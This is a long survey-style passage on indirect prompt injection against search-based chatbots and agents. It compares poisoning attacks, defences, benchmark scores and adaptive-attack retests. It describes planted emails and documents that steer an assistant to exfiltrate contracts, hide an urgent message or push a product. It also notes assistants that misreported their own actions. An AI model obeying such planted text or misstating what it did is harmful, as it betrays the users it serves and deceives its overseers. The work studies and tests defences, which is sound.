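GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is several generations old, and tests on newer models only partly show whether its results still hold. Thornton tried 15 scenarios on each of five models and got harmful instructions into the answer 46.7% of the time with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. But he put the planted documents directly in the model's input, and he measured whether the answer repeated dangerous advice, which is closer to planting falsehoods than to hijacking an agent. *LivePI* (2026) reports that injections arriving by email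 succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time on models including GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those rates are far below 80%, but they don't show how much of the resistance was due to search and how much to the models. No one seems to have tested a current model with a full mailbox and a real search step, and the 80% figure shouldn't be treated as the result of such a test.

### Rewording, filtering and masking

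Chang and colleagues tested three defences that a company could add without retraining anything.

The software can reword the user's question before searching, so that planted text tuned to the original wording no longer matches it as well. Rewording lowered the planted text's retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points in most collections, but the rate fell to around 44% in the COVID collection. When the researchers tuned the text against several rewordings at once and tested it on different ones, the rate recovered in every collection.

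A filter can screen for unnatural text using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. In the finance collection, genuine documents averaged 46.6 and planted ones 154.1, but repeating the planted text within the document lowered its score to 14.4, because repetition is easy to predict. A filter could also reject unusually low scores, but it would then probably flag forms and legal boilerplate.

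The last defence blanks out words to try to remove the added tokens. Blanking ten words at random had no effect. Blanking exactly the added tokens did reduce retrieval, but a defender has no good way to find them, since they can be ordinary words such as "business", the most common added token in the finance collection.

A more direct filter rejects documents that repeat too much of the question. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this harms ordinary search. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, a filter that rejected near-complete copies of the question kept out all the planted copies and barely harmed ordinary search. On NFCorpus, the same filter halved the quality of ordinary search, because many of the questions are only two or three words long and a good document naturally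 contains all of them. Planted documents with just four words from the question mostly got past the filter on SciFact. A filter strict enough to catch them severely degraded ordinary search in both collections.

### Keyword search and reranking

Chang and colleagues attacked systems that ranked passages by embedding alone, and they list keyword search and reranking as untested. Many companies use one or both.

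Hybrid search combines the embedding score with a keyword score, which is higher when a document shares words with the question, especially rare ones. Thornton ran 50 attacks on a collection of about 68,000 security questions and answers. Each attack used a pair of documents and counted as a success only if both reached the top five results. With embeddings alone, 38% succeeded, and with hybrid search, none did. When he tuned the documents for both scores, between 20% and 44% succeeded, but he tested these against a sample of only 2,000 documents, so they had less competition.

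The drop to zero is encouraging, but I-need-both is a demanding standard.

In 72% of the embedding-only attacks, at least one of the two documents reached the top five results, which is enough to deliver a planted instruction. On a Wikipedia collection, hybrid search retrieved both documents every time.

Keyword scoring also does nothing against a document that copies the question, because the copy contains all the question's words. Sung and colleagues planted such documents, with injection text attached, for 623 questions. With hybrid search, a single planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact question and 89% of NFCorpus questions. Hybrid search therefore defends well against text tuned only for embeddings but poorly against plain copying. Chang and colleagues found that copying worked only about 20% of the time on a collection of debating arguments, though the "questions" there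 average 193 words.

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each of the leading candidates, perhaps 100 documents, and reorders them before the software keeps the top few. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. This reranker cut the success rate of plain prompt injection from 67.2% to 2.4%, and that of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%. An extra step may explain part of the drop. They attached the question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted document gained nothing by containing the question. A company that installs a reranker without this step may get less protection.

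They then wrote false passages in a style that rerankers score highly and changed about 1% of the characters using the reranker. The success rate rose back to 72.2%, or 63.0% without access to the reranker. TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar documents and resolves conflicts between them, reduced the 72.2% rate to 48.0% but made answers take about five times as long.

Splitting documents into pieces can also break an attack, because the text that matches the question may end up in a different piece from the text that does the harm. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) combined splitting with reranking, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 88.2% to 13.3%. An attack designed for that pipeline reached 92.2%. Their pieces were at most 512 characters long. OpenAI's default pieces are several times as long, so a short planted document would often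 stay whole.

| Test | Step added | What counts as success | Before | After | Attack adapted to the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Keyword scoring | Both planted documents in the top five | 38% | 0% | 20–44% |
| Yang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | Reranker | Attacker's answer given | 72.6% | 34.8% | 72.2% |
| Nie and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | Splitting and reranker | Attacker's answer given | 88.2% | 13.3% | 92.2% |

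The adapted attacks in the last two rows planted false answers, and rerankers favor passages that answer the question. A command addressed to an AI assistant doesn't read like an answer, which may be why plain injection fell so much further than PoisonedRAG. Rerankers might therefore work better against planted instructions than the table suggests, but neither team tested an injection adapted to the reranker.

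### Unknown questions and closed collections

All of these attackers had some idea of what the user would ask. In a real company they would have to guess, but the guess needn't be exact. Sung and colleagues took 162 longer questions, with about 11 significant words each, and planted five documents per question that contained only a few of those words, picked at random. Two words got a planted document into the top ten for 39.5% of the questions, and four words did so for 89.5%. The results with reworded questions also suggest that a rough guess can work. An attacker who expects staff to ask about train fares probably doesn't need to predict the exact wording, but targeting a rare or unusual question is much harder.

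Attackers would also have to either work without seeing the target's system or find out about it. In a preliminary study, Thornton used about 157,000 documents from a network security company. Planted documents tuned for other collections never succeeded. Those tuned with the company's own embedding model always ranked first or second, though he tried only three scenarios.

None of these experiments tested access controls. If a chatbot searches only documents that the user can read, an attacker has to plant the document somewhere that user has access to. Restricting who can write documents probably helps more. It would keep an outsider from editing the travel wiki, though not a disgruntled colleague. Neither restriction protects a mailbox much, because strangers can send email to it and its owner can read what they send. Chang and colleagues needed to get only one message into the mailbox.

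## Laboratory tests of whether agents obey what they retrieve

A planted instruction that the search step retrieves does harm only if the agent follows it. Researchers usually test whether agents follow such instructions separately from retrieval, by giving an agent a document or web page that already contains the instruction and recording what the agent does. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal within a stated number of tries. Published rates for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, range from 0% to 78.6%, so a rate means little unless the testers explain how they measured it.

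### How AgentDojo scores an agent

In 2024, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Wen and colleagues compared CaMeL with AgentSys. Each test combines a user's task, an attacker's goal and a set of simulated tools. In the office tests, for example, the tools read and change an invented mailbox, calendar and file store, and any email the agent sends stays within the simulation.

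The manager's request from the CaMeL example would make a typical test. The user's task would be to send Dana the summary, and the attacker's goal would be to steal the contracts. Before the run, the testing software plants an instruction in one of the emails. The agent then searches the mailbox, reads the results and decides on its next step, as it would in a real office. When it stops, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox to see whether Dana was sent a suitable message and whether any contracts were sent outside.

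Testers score the two checks separately because any combination of results is possible. An agent that sends both messages has finished the manager's task and carried out the attack, and the manager may notice nothing. If it sends neither, it has resisted the attack but failed to do the task. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for security alone, so testers also run the tasks without planted text to measure what the agent can normally do.

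AgentDojo's original release had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in four groups. Pairing each goal with every task in its group gives 629 tests. The best agents of 2024 finished fewer than two thirds of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks against them succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences. It can show little further improvement, since CaMeL and AgentSys already stop nearly all of its attacks. Its supplied attack texts are also public, so developers may have trained newer models on them. Other researchers can add their own attacks, which keeps the environment useful after the original ones become outdated.

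InjecAgent, which Qiusi Zhan and colleagues also published in 2024, is simpler. The testers write a tool's response in advance, with the planted instruction inside it, and check whether the model's next step is the one the attacker wanted. The test takes few resources to run, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have completed a longer attack. In WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web-browsing agents by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, agents began to follow the planted instruction in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Many of those agents were safe only because they lacked the skill to finish the attack, and they will lose that protection as they improve.

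### Scores of current models

Developers now publish most of their injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. These tests have also become outdated quickly. One of them is Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark that the AI security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and almost never even with 100. With success rates this close to zero, the benchmark can't measure further progress.

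Anthropic has since replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and using graphical interfaces. In August 2026 the Japanese site TechFeed reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

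Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust yet on the IPI benchmark. The card calls the benchmark external, although TechFeed lists Anthropic among its developers, along with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared. A model can evidently get better at ignoring a third party's instructions in a web page while getting worse at refusing harmful requests from the user.

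Newer models haven't always resisted injections better than older ones. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, though its safeguards made up the difference.

OpenAI publishes a robustness score, for which higher is better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the company's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one direct attack in 10,000 worked and about one indirect attack in 35. For anyone connecting the model to a mailbox, the score for typed attacks would be a very misleading guide to how it handles attacks planted in emails.

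The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests long office assignments, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and uses fixed rules to check whether an attack led to data theft, ransomware or unauthorised changes. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This shows that the model isn't immune, but not how often such attacks work. PromptArmor also presents high success rates as one of the benchmark's main strengths, whereas a model developer would rather publish low ones, so the two have reasons to choose different attacks.

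### Why the rates do not make a league table

It is tempting to set GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% beside Opus 5's 0.2% and conclude that OpenAI's model is 14 times as vulnerable. The numbers don't support this, because the two companies used different attacks on different tasks. Even results for a single model vary enormously with the setting:

| Model | Where the agent worked | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
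|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, and a later VentureBeat article reported the Opus 4.8 figures from the May card. In every row except the first, the model was "thinking", or writing out its reasoning before it acted. With thinking off and safeguards on, no attack on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded in any of 129 environments.

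The last two rows show the same model with and without safeguards, and they differ by a factor of 63. Safeguards are extra protections a developer puts around a model, such as detectors that scan what it reads. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 4.8 may not have the same ones, in which case 31.5% is the more relevant figure. In Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1, a detector could block a request and pass it to Opus 4.8 to answer instead, so Fable 5.1's score measures the two models and the detector together.

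The attacker's skill matters at least as much. For its GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, OpenAI tested attacks it already knew, and only against connectors, which link a chatbot to outside services. If Ye and colleagues are right that models resist injections by recognising familiar patterns, a test of known attacks will make models look more resistant than they are. Gray Swan let people attack however they liked in a public competition that drew more than 272,000 attempts, and no model withstood them all.

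Testers also count successes differently. Suppose they make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeed ten times in all. The rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so it is 10% if all the successes came in one scenario and 100% if each scenario had one. Kashyap and colleagues report per-scenario rates for Argus, allowing five runs per attack.

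Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. For Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, testers planted an instruction on a web page and gave the link to twelve consumer assistants. One obeyed, and three warned the user. They relied on their web server's logs because assistants in two earlier tests had misreported their own behaviour. AgentDojo avoids this problem by checking the simulated mailbox instead of asking the agent what it did.

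A fair comparison would run many models through the same test and change one element at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method like this, from a study of 14 models published in October, that is "adaptive" and isolates variables. These two aims conflict somewhat, because an attacker who adapts will end up using different texts on different models. Testers can still give the attacker the same method and the same number of tries against each model, and the result then measures how well a model withstands a certain amount of effort.

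### What repetition does to a small rate

Anthropic has reported that an adaptive attacker who combines several known techniques succeeds 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk, largely because attackers can try repeatedly.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 − p. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

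chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of at least one success passes one half at the 69th attempt. At a 0.1% success rate, that would take 693 attempts, which is a real obstacle if each attempt costs money or might alert someone, but a small one for a person sending emails automatically.

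The formula depends on independence, and published results depart from it:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
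| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rounding makes the predictions for the smallest rates imprecise, but it can't explain the whole difference even for Opus 5, because any single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2% would predict at least 2.2%.

The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 2% of the time in the rest, the average is still 1%. After 100 attempts, however, the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success in the vulnerable half and none in the other, so the overall chance is 43% instead of 63%. Any variation between scenarios lowers the overall figure, provided attempts within each scenario are independent. In the extreme case, attacks always work in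 one scenario in 100 and never work in the others, so the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

The average success rate can understate the risk from a real attacker, who can concentrate on the companies whose agents are in the vulnerable half, where the chance of success is much higher.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Suppose an attacker has 100 different wordings, exactly one of which works on a particular agent. A wording chosen at random succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker who tries each one once is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from failures would also do better on later attempts than on the first. So if an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts can be higher or lower than 63%.

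Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the expected number of hijacked agents is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents all run the same model in much the same way, they may tend to fail together. Most emails might then hijack no agents, while an occasional one hijacks many.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result compared with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but 129 scenarios are too few to show whether the problem is solved or successful attacks are just rare. If the true chance of a successful attack were 2.3% per scenario, testers would still see no successful attacks about one time in 20.

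### Harms outside the usual scores

AgentDojo's security check tests for an action the user never wanted. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies an attacker that instead gets the user to approve the action. The study covers proactive agents, which make suggestions without waiting for a separate request each time. The attacker is a company that knows nothing about the user and can write only the text accompanying the product it sells.

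Suppose someone's agent is comparing three booking tools, and the maker of one has planted instructions in its product's listing telling the agent to keep that tool at the centre of the comparison, relate it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist. The instructions are the same for every reader, but the agent fills in personal details from the user's notes, so the company gets a tailored sales pitch without seeing the notes.

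Wang and colleagues built 144 tests by combining 24 kinds of task, two user profiles and three levels of difficulty. In each test the agent chose among three invented products, and accurate public records described all three. The attacker's product was sometimes better than the others, sometimes comparable and sometimes worse, but it always met the user's basic requirements. GPT-5 acted as the agent in three existing research environments, and six language models took turns simulating the user. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated user explicitly chose the attacker's product.

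In an environment called PARE, the average share choosing that product across the six simulated users rose from 9.5% with neutral text to 86.9% with the planted instructions. It rose from 15.9% to 62.8% in TGL and from 27.0% to 60.6% in ProPerSim. Worse products gained less than good ones, but the instructions still led some users to choose them.

Relating the product to the user had the largest effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, an instruction to focus on the product raised the product's share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to relate it to the user raised the share further, to 79.9%, whereas adding an instruction to offer help lowered it to 34.0%. All three instructions together gave 88.2%. The researchers then showed saved proposals to the simulated user again. Roughly doubling the length of impersonal proposals raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while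 shorter proposals that correctly matched the product to the user reached 90.7%.

Some of this effect may be due to a weak baseline. In PARE, GPT-5 almost never used the user's notes to support the target product unless the planted text included an instruction to do so. The attacked and unattacked agents therefore also differed in whether they personalised their recommendations. In ProPerSim, which already supplies the agent with details from the user's history, the instruction to personalise added only 4.9 percentage points. A fairer baseline would be an agent told to personalise its advice about all three products equally.

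All the users were also language models, so the percentages don't estimate how many people would be persuaded. In a small follow-up with conversations of up to five exchanges, the simulated user gave full approval in six of 25 tasks under attack and two of 25 without an attack.

The study still exposes a weakness in the defences described earlier. Meta's Rule of Two and CaMeL both leave some decisions to a person, and this attack influences that person's judgement. The agent uses no forbidden tool, leaks no data and recommends a product that matches its listing, so a check for unauthorised actions would miss the attack.

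The usual scores can also miss attacks that unfold slowly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classified 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up from one session to the next. Greshake and colleagues' pirate, which came back when the assistant reread its notes, is a mild example of such an attack. Chu did the classification alone, and the search mostly left out conference talks and company reports, so a benchmark may exist outside the papers surveyed. Researchers have demonstrated individual attacks of this kind. MINJA, a 2025 attack that Chu cites, used only ordinary queries to put malicious entries into an agent's memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That rate measures only whether the entry was stored, not whether the agent later acted on it.

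## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

CaMeL keeps a planted instruction from adding a step to an agent's plan, because ordinary software carries out the plan. Many common defences instead depend on a model or classifier reacting correctly to text that an attacker wrote. They mark untrusted text, train the model to rank its sources of instructions, detect planted instructions, or check an agent's actions while it runs. Researchers can't tell from the design alone how often these defences will work, so they have to measure it, and the result depends on how hard the attacker tries.

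### Marking, ranking and detecting

In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues introduced spotlighting, which alters untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the rest of its input. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe the version they used in a Microsoft contest. The software wrapped emails in markers with random endings and replaced every space with a short random string. If that string were "^", a supplier's email would reach the model as "The^project^is^on^schedule". The operator then tells the model in its prompt not to follow instructions in text that looks like this. An attacker can't easily fake the end of the email without knowing the marker. But the model still reads the attacker's words, and the rule against obeying them is only another instruction, which it may not follow. Prompt sandwiching, a simpler defence, repeats the user's request after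 the untrusted text.

Other developers change the model through training. The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, trains a model to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and both over anything in a web page or tool result. SecAlign, from Sizhe Chen and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys a planted instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second. Neither method requires changing the model's architecture, unlike ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of untrusted text.

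Detectors look for injections without changing the main model. The ones that use the least compute are small classifiers, such as Meta's PromptGuard, trained on harmless text and known injections. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether a text contains an injection. TaskTracker compares the main model's internal activity before and after it reads an email, and flags changes that suggest the model has taken up a different task. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, an instruction in the document probably caused it.

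### One planted document in 100,000

A detector can have impressive error rates and still be nearly useless as an alarm. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents and one contains a planted instruction. Its detector flags 99% of planted documents and 1% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly flag the planted document, along with about 1,000 others. The chance that a flagged document really is planted is

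P(planted | flagged) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, b is the share of documents that are planted and f is the false-alarm rate. With d = 0.99, b = 0.00001 and f = 0.01, the answer is about 0.1%. An administrator who spends two minutes on each flagged document would need more than 33 hours to check them all. If the software drops flagged documents automatically, the chatbot loses 1% of the company's documents, probably including a good many how-to guides and policies, because those are full of instructions.

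The same detector's alarms are correct much more often where attacks are common. In a mailbox where one email in 100 is planted, half of its alarms would be correct.

Small tests can't establish a false-alarm rate low enough for the company's 100,000 documents. Abdelnabi and colleagues' LLM judge raised no false alarms on their 300 synthetic emails, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of emails would also raise none in a test of that size about one time in 20.

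### Twelve defences retested

Developers have often tested these defences on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker whose email fails can reword it and send it again.

Testing a defence only against a benchmark's supplied attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran one of AgentDojo's supplied attacks on GPT-5 Mini without any defence, and it never succeeded. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could therefore have added a worthless detector to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

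Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the SecAlign method, the reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the researchers reached 96%. Data Sentinel, a detector, was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the researchers evaded it in every case. They also succeeded in every case against StruQ, an earlier training method. The jailbreak defences, Circuit Breakers and RPO, failed in 100% and 98% of cases.

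For the other seven defences, Nasr and colleagues compared AgentDojo's supplied attack with adaptive ones on 80 scenarios. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete:

| Defence | Supplied attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
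| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 57.7% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent failed almost half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do. PromptGuard had little effect on the agent's ordinary tasks, but it stopped few attacks. The Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that the detector made impossible, so its 81% on GPT-5 Mini doesn't mean that the detector made the model more vulnerable.

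Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and prompt sandwiching add no robustness. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect that a bigger attack budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini. This seems likely, but they didn't test it.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, who could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and see the detector's score after each one. A stranger emailing a company wouldn't see that score, but could practise on a private copy of any of the four detectors except Model Armor, which is proprietary.

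The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both they and the automated attack tried, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75% and the participants together in all 29. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because these fix the plan in advance, so an attack would be bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

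### 461,640 emails to one assistant

LLMail-Inject, the Microsoft contest, tested the whole path from mailbox to harmful action. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, and Abdelnabi and colleagues told them how the levels and defences worked. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In two of the four levels, the assistant read the latest emails. In the other two, it searched the mailbox for a topic such as the second-quarter budget and read the ten most relevant results. The hardest level also required stealing a profit forecast from another email.

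Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. Of about 371,000 in the first phase, the search step kept out only about 9,000. This is little evidence about real mailboxes, since participants knew what the user would ask and half of the levels involved no search. About 3,000 submissions, less than 1%, succeeded completely. Another 21,400 led the assistant to send the right message to the right address, but a detector flagged them, so detectors caught about 88% of the submissions that would otherwise have worked.

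The organisers later ran the detectors on every first-phase email that had triggered the email tool. The results look very different from the share of teams that eventually beat each defence:

| Defence | Saved attacks flagged | Teams that beat it, hardest level | Average failed tries before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | – | 52.9% | – |
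| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 99.7% | 16.6% | – |

The middle column covers GPT-4o-mini only, the last column averages over all levels, and the 99.7% comes from the three detectors without spotlighting. The LLM judge missed only six in 1,000 saved attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that attacked it at the hardest level succeeded. These results can differ this much because a detection rate is an average over a collection of emails, while a team could discard its failures and needed only one success.

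With spotlighting, almost no attack worked on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, when the input contained many emails. But Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't cope with the altered text.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. None of the 90,916 new submissions beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is the contest's most encouraging result, but the second phase left out the levels with a search step, and the organisers changed too much at once to identify which change helped. The attackers had also improved, and the original text classifier flagged only 42.5% of the second-phase attacks that triggered the tool.

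The collected emails, which people wrote to fool other models, also provide a test for models trained to resist prompt injection. Meta SecAlign followed the injected instructions in 32% of them, compared with less than 5% on older benchmarks. GPT-5 did so in 22.8%, even though the organisers supplied the emails as tool output, which the instruction hierarchy ranks lowest. The organisers also had a language model write 500 new emails using the same techniques, without refining any that failed. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

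### Attacks that carry over between models

Gray Swan tested 22 models in the contest behind its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Attempts to extract confidential information worked 29.8% of the time when the instruction came through third-party content and 7.8% when the participant typed it.

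A later contest dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the contest's 464 participants made the roughly 272,000 attempts mentioned earlier and succeeded 8,648 times against 13 models. In most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In one, a planted email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent mail.

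Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, but the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. Dziemian and colleagues are therefore too reassuring when they cite the information participants had as grounds for calling the rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

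The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Choosing an unusual model therefore gives a company little protection, since an attack that beats the most robust model will often beat the unusual one too. Newer models can still be much harder to fool. The full set of 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

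One template, with small changes of wording, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, so a large collection of attacks can contain less variety than its size suggests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, also warns of this repetition and reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money for finding new attacks, compared with $40,000 for the contest on indirect injection.

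### Checks while the agent runs

A text classifier has to classify an email without information about what the agent will do with it. Two systems from 2026 run their checks after the agent proposes an action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the action depends on instructions in the retrieved text.

Suppose the manager's assistant has read the supplier's email and proposes to send the contracts to an outside address. AgentSentry pauses and reruns that decision without carrying anything out. In one run it keeps the manager's request and the emails unchanged. In another it replaces the request with a fixed question about whether the emails try to control the assistant, and if so in which passages. It then removes those passages and repeats both runs. The main measure is

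dependence = P(action | request, original emails) − P(action | request, cleaned emails)

The reported tests used one run for each condition, so each probability is 0 or 1. The assistant proposes sending the contracts only when the planted passage is present, for a score of 1 − 0 = 1. It proposes sending Dana the report either way, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. AgentSentry intervenes if the score is above zero and the runs with the fixed question also link the removed passage to an action. It then lets the assistant continue the manager's task with the cleaned emails. It also looks for trends over three successive tool results, to catch influence that builds gradually.

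With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 attack tests in a newer release of AgentDojo succeeded on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-Max. AgentSentry intervened needlessly in 2.1% to 5.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% to 65% for a text classifier in the same tests. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 78.4% to 76.3% on GPT-4o and from 85.6% to 80.4% on Qwen3-Max, but rose slightly on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main drawback was slower performance, since an ordinary task on Qwen3-Max took 38 seconds on average instead of 17.

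MELON stops the agent when it detects an attack, while AgentSentry lets it continue, which makes a large difference to how many tasks it completes. On GPT-4o, MELON cut the attack success rate to about 1%, but the agent completed only 30% of its tasks under attack, compared with 74% with AgentSentry.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also worked against AgentSentry. With so few attacks, the true rate at which such attacks get past AgentSentry could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. Both successful attacks planted a false recipient that looked like ordinary data, but AgentSentry removes passages that contain instructions. In a separate test with longer workflows, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened needlessly in 9 of 96 harmless runs. Because the designers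 wrote the attacks themselves, an outside team with a budget like Nasr and colleagues' might well find more weaknesses.

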